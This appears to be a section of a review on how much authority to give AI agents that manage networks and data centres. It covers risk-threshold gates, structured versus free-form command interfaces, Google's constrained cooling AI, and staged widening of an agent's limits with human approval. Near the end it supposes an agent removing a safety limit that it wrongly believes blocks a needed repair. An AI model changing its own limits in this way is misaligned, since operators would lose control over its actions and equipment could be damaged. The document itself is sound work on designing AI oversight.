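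Most of the safety benefit comes from refusing a fairly small number of clearly risky actions, and an operator who refuses only those gives up little adaptability. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.55 prevents at least 8 points of harm and loses 4 points of recovery. Leaving aside staff time, that is worthwhile even if a harm is only half as bad as a failed recovery. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.9 prevents less than 4 further points of harm and loses 25 points of recovery, which is worthwhile only if a harm is more than six times as bad as a failed recovery.

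The exact figures deserve some caution. Harm stays below 4% in a range that includes the default threshold of 0.6, but the main results for that setting show collateral damage of 5.2%. Harm and collateral damage may be different measures, but Cai and colleagues do not define harm separately.

Another result fits poorly with the curve. Removing the gate altogether lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, which the paper attributes to risky repairs causing further failures. Yet loosening the gate to 0.3 raised recovery to 94%. At that setting the gate stops only 5% of actions, so allowing those few actions would have to cause a drop from 94% to roughly 70%. This is possible if the system tries several repairs in each incident and one bad repair can spoil the rest, but it needs an explanation. The curve comes from one application and five faults, so an operator should draw a new one for each system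 instead of copying the recommended threshold.

### How much the interface lets an agent say

Part of GuardedAct's improvement came from giving the model a short list of actions instead of free-form commands. *ANI-Gamut* varies this interface while keeping the model, task and step limit the same. At one extreme, the agent can type any command on each network device. At the other, it submits a single structured request for a service that may span many devices. A separate program then works out the changes to each device, checks the result and reverses everything if a step fails.

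In the main test, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's live 25-site network, move two and remove one. With free-form commands, it failed in all six runs. It set up about 85% of the required connections each time but used up its 40 steps before finishing. With structured requests, it succeeded in all six runs, in about three steps each, and used roughly 42,000 tokens instead of 375,000. Even with so few runs, a difference this consistent is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031).

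The structured interface also did better when the network was faulty. With packet loss and isolated machines, the agent connected a new customer in all four runs using the structured interface and in none of the four using free-form commands. The agent that typed commands had to inspect the broken network to choose its next step, while the structured request travelled over a separate channel that the faults did not affect. This difference may explain some of the gap, but *ANI-Gamut* does not separate its effect from those of the structured format or the automatic reversal.

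The program behind the interface did much of the work that the agent would otherwise have had to do. Engineers wrote and tested its procedure once, and every later run benefited. But this also means the agent succeeded on a task that somebody had foreseen. A structured interface can't express a change that its designers left out. *ANI-Gamut* acknowledges this and suggests that free-form commands might work better for tasks such as fine-tuning how routers choose paths, although the pilot did not test any such tasks.

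An operator could offer both a structured interface and a free-form one. The agent would use structured requests for ordinary work and ask for free-form access only when no structured request fits the fault. Each free-form command would then have to pass a stricter check or be approved by a person. By counting the requests for free-form access, the operator could also measure how often the structured interface falls short.

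No run damaged another customer's service, so the list of forbidden commands that the team added in some runs had no such damage to prevent. But there were far too few runs to show that damage is rare; the structured interface had only ten. If the true rate of damage is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the "rule of three": after *n* runs without damage, an operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without damage, and showing that it meets the one-in-100,000 standard that *ANI-Gamut* sets for deployment would take about 300,000.

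### Narrower limits in Google's data centres

Google accepted a smaller benefit in exchange for safety in a system it put into service before language-model agents existed. In 2016, Google and its sister company DeepMind built an AI system that recommended settings for cooling data centres, and operators carried out the recommendations by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much energy without manual work.

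The later version controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions, then picks the most efficient of those that meet the operators' safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a second set of constraints before applying them. If the AI violates a constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return to conventional rules at any time.

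Google also deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao say this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability, but they don't say how much. Savings still grew from 12% when the system took direct control to about 30% nine months later, which they attribute to the growing amount of training data. In winter, for example, the system learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling and surprised the operators.

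An AI system can find new solutions within limits that people set, as long as the limits leave enough room. This works well for cooling because its settings vary continuously, so a slightly narrower range usually means a slightly smaller saving. But repairing a broken service is often all or nothing, and if a safety check blocks the one necessary command, the whole repair fails.

The size of the benefit also depends on the site. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two other facilities, and lists satisfying the constraints among the main difficulties. These figures don't show how much the constraints reduced the savings either, because nobody ran the same buildings without them. Operators will rarely agree to that experiment on real equipment, so estimates will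 have to come mostly from simulators.

### Widening the limits, and who decides

Google planned to widen its AI's operating range as the technology matured. Widening an agent's authority with experience means the operator doesn't have to settle the trade-off between safety and adaptability in advance. An agent might begin with read-only access, move on to reversible changes to one service, and later work on several.

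Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that an agent with more autonomy needs more structure around it. They would expand its authority only when the operator has a measurable signal of trouble, a planned response to that signal, and a named person responsible for escalations. Signals might include near misses or how often the agent reaches a limit. A serious breach would immediately narrow the permitted actions, repeated breaches would return the system to a conservative policy, and a lasting high-risk state would require a person to authorise each commitment. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a running system.

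The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to widen an agent's limits. Suppose an agent may change a server's power limit by 5% at a time and makes ten changes a day. After 300 changes over 30 days without harm, the operator can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such changes are harmful. Reaching 0.1% takes 300 days. The count should restart with each new version of the model, since it may be less safe than the old one, as GPT-5.3 was in RAIL Guard. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the agent may never build the record it needs for the wider limits.

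A clean record at 5% is also weak evidence about changes of 20%, because the limit kept the agent from making any. The operator could simulate larger changes first, then allow 7% on a few servers. Engineers can rerun refused commands in a digital twin to find limits that mostly block safe commands, and then examine those limits. They should still look at the harmful commands separately, since a limit that blocks ninety safe commands and one disastrous one may be worth keeping.

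An agent should not be able to change its own limits, because it might remove one that it wrongly believes is blocking the right repair. A reviewer model that shares the agent's mistakes should not be able to change them either. A program can safely tighten limits in most cases, since tightening them by mistake usually just prevents some repairs. Widening them by mistake can damage equipment, so a person should approve any increase. Google's operators kept this power over the cooling system's limits. Dai and colleagues propose writing down in advance who may authorise what.

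That person should probably not be the engineer who is waiting for the repair. Someone who deals with false rejections every day sees the work the gate delays, but rarely sees the accidents it prevents. The engineer could propose a wider limit, and the person responsible for the equipment could review the refused commands and the near misses before approving it.

Gradually widening an agent's permissions works best for common tasks, which soon provide hundreds of examples. Unforeseen faults are too rare to provide that much experience, so the agent will have the least authority where its adaptability would be most useful. An operator could prepare a wider set of permissions for emergencies, test it in simulation, and let a named person activate it for a single incident. The permissions should expire automatically, since people busy with an emergency may forget to withdraw them.
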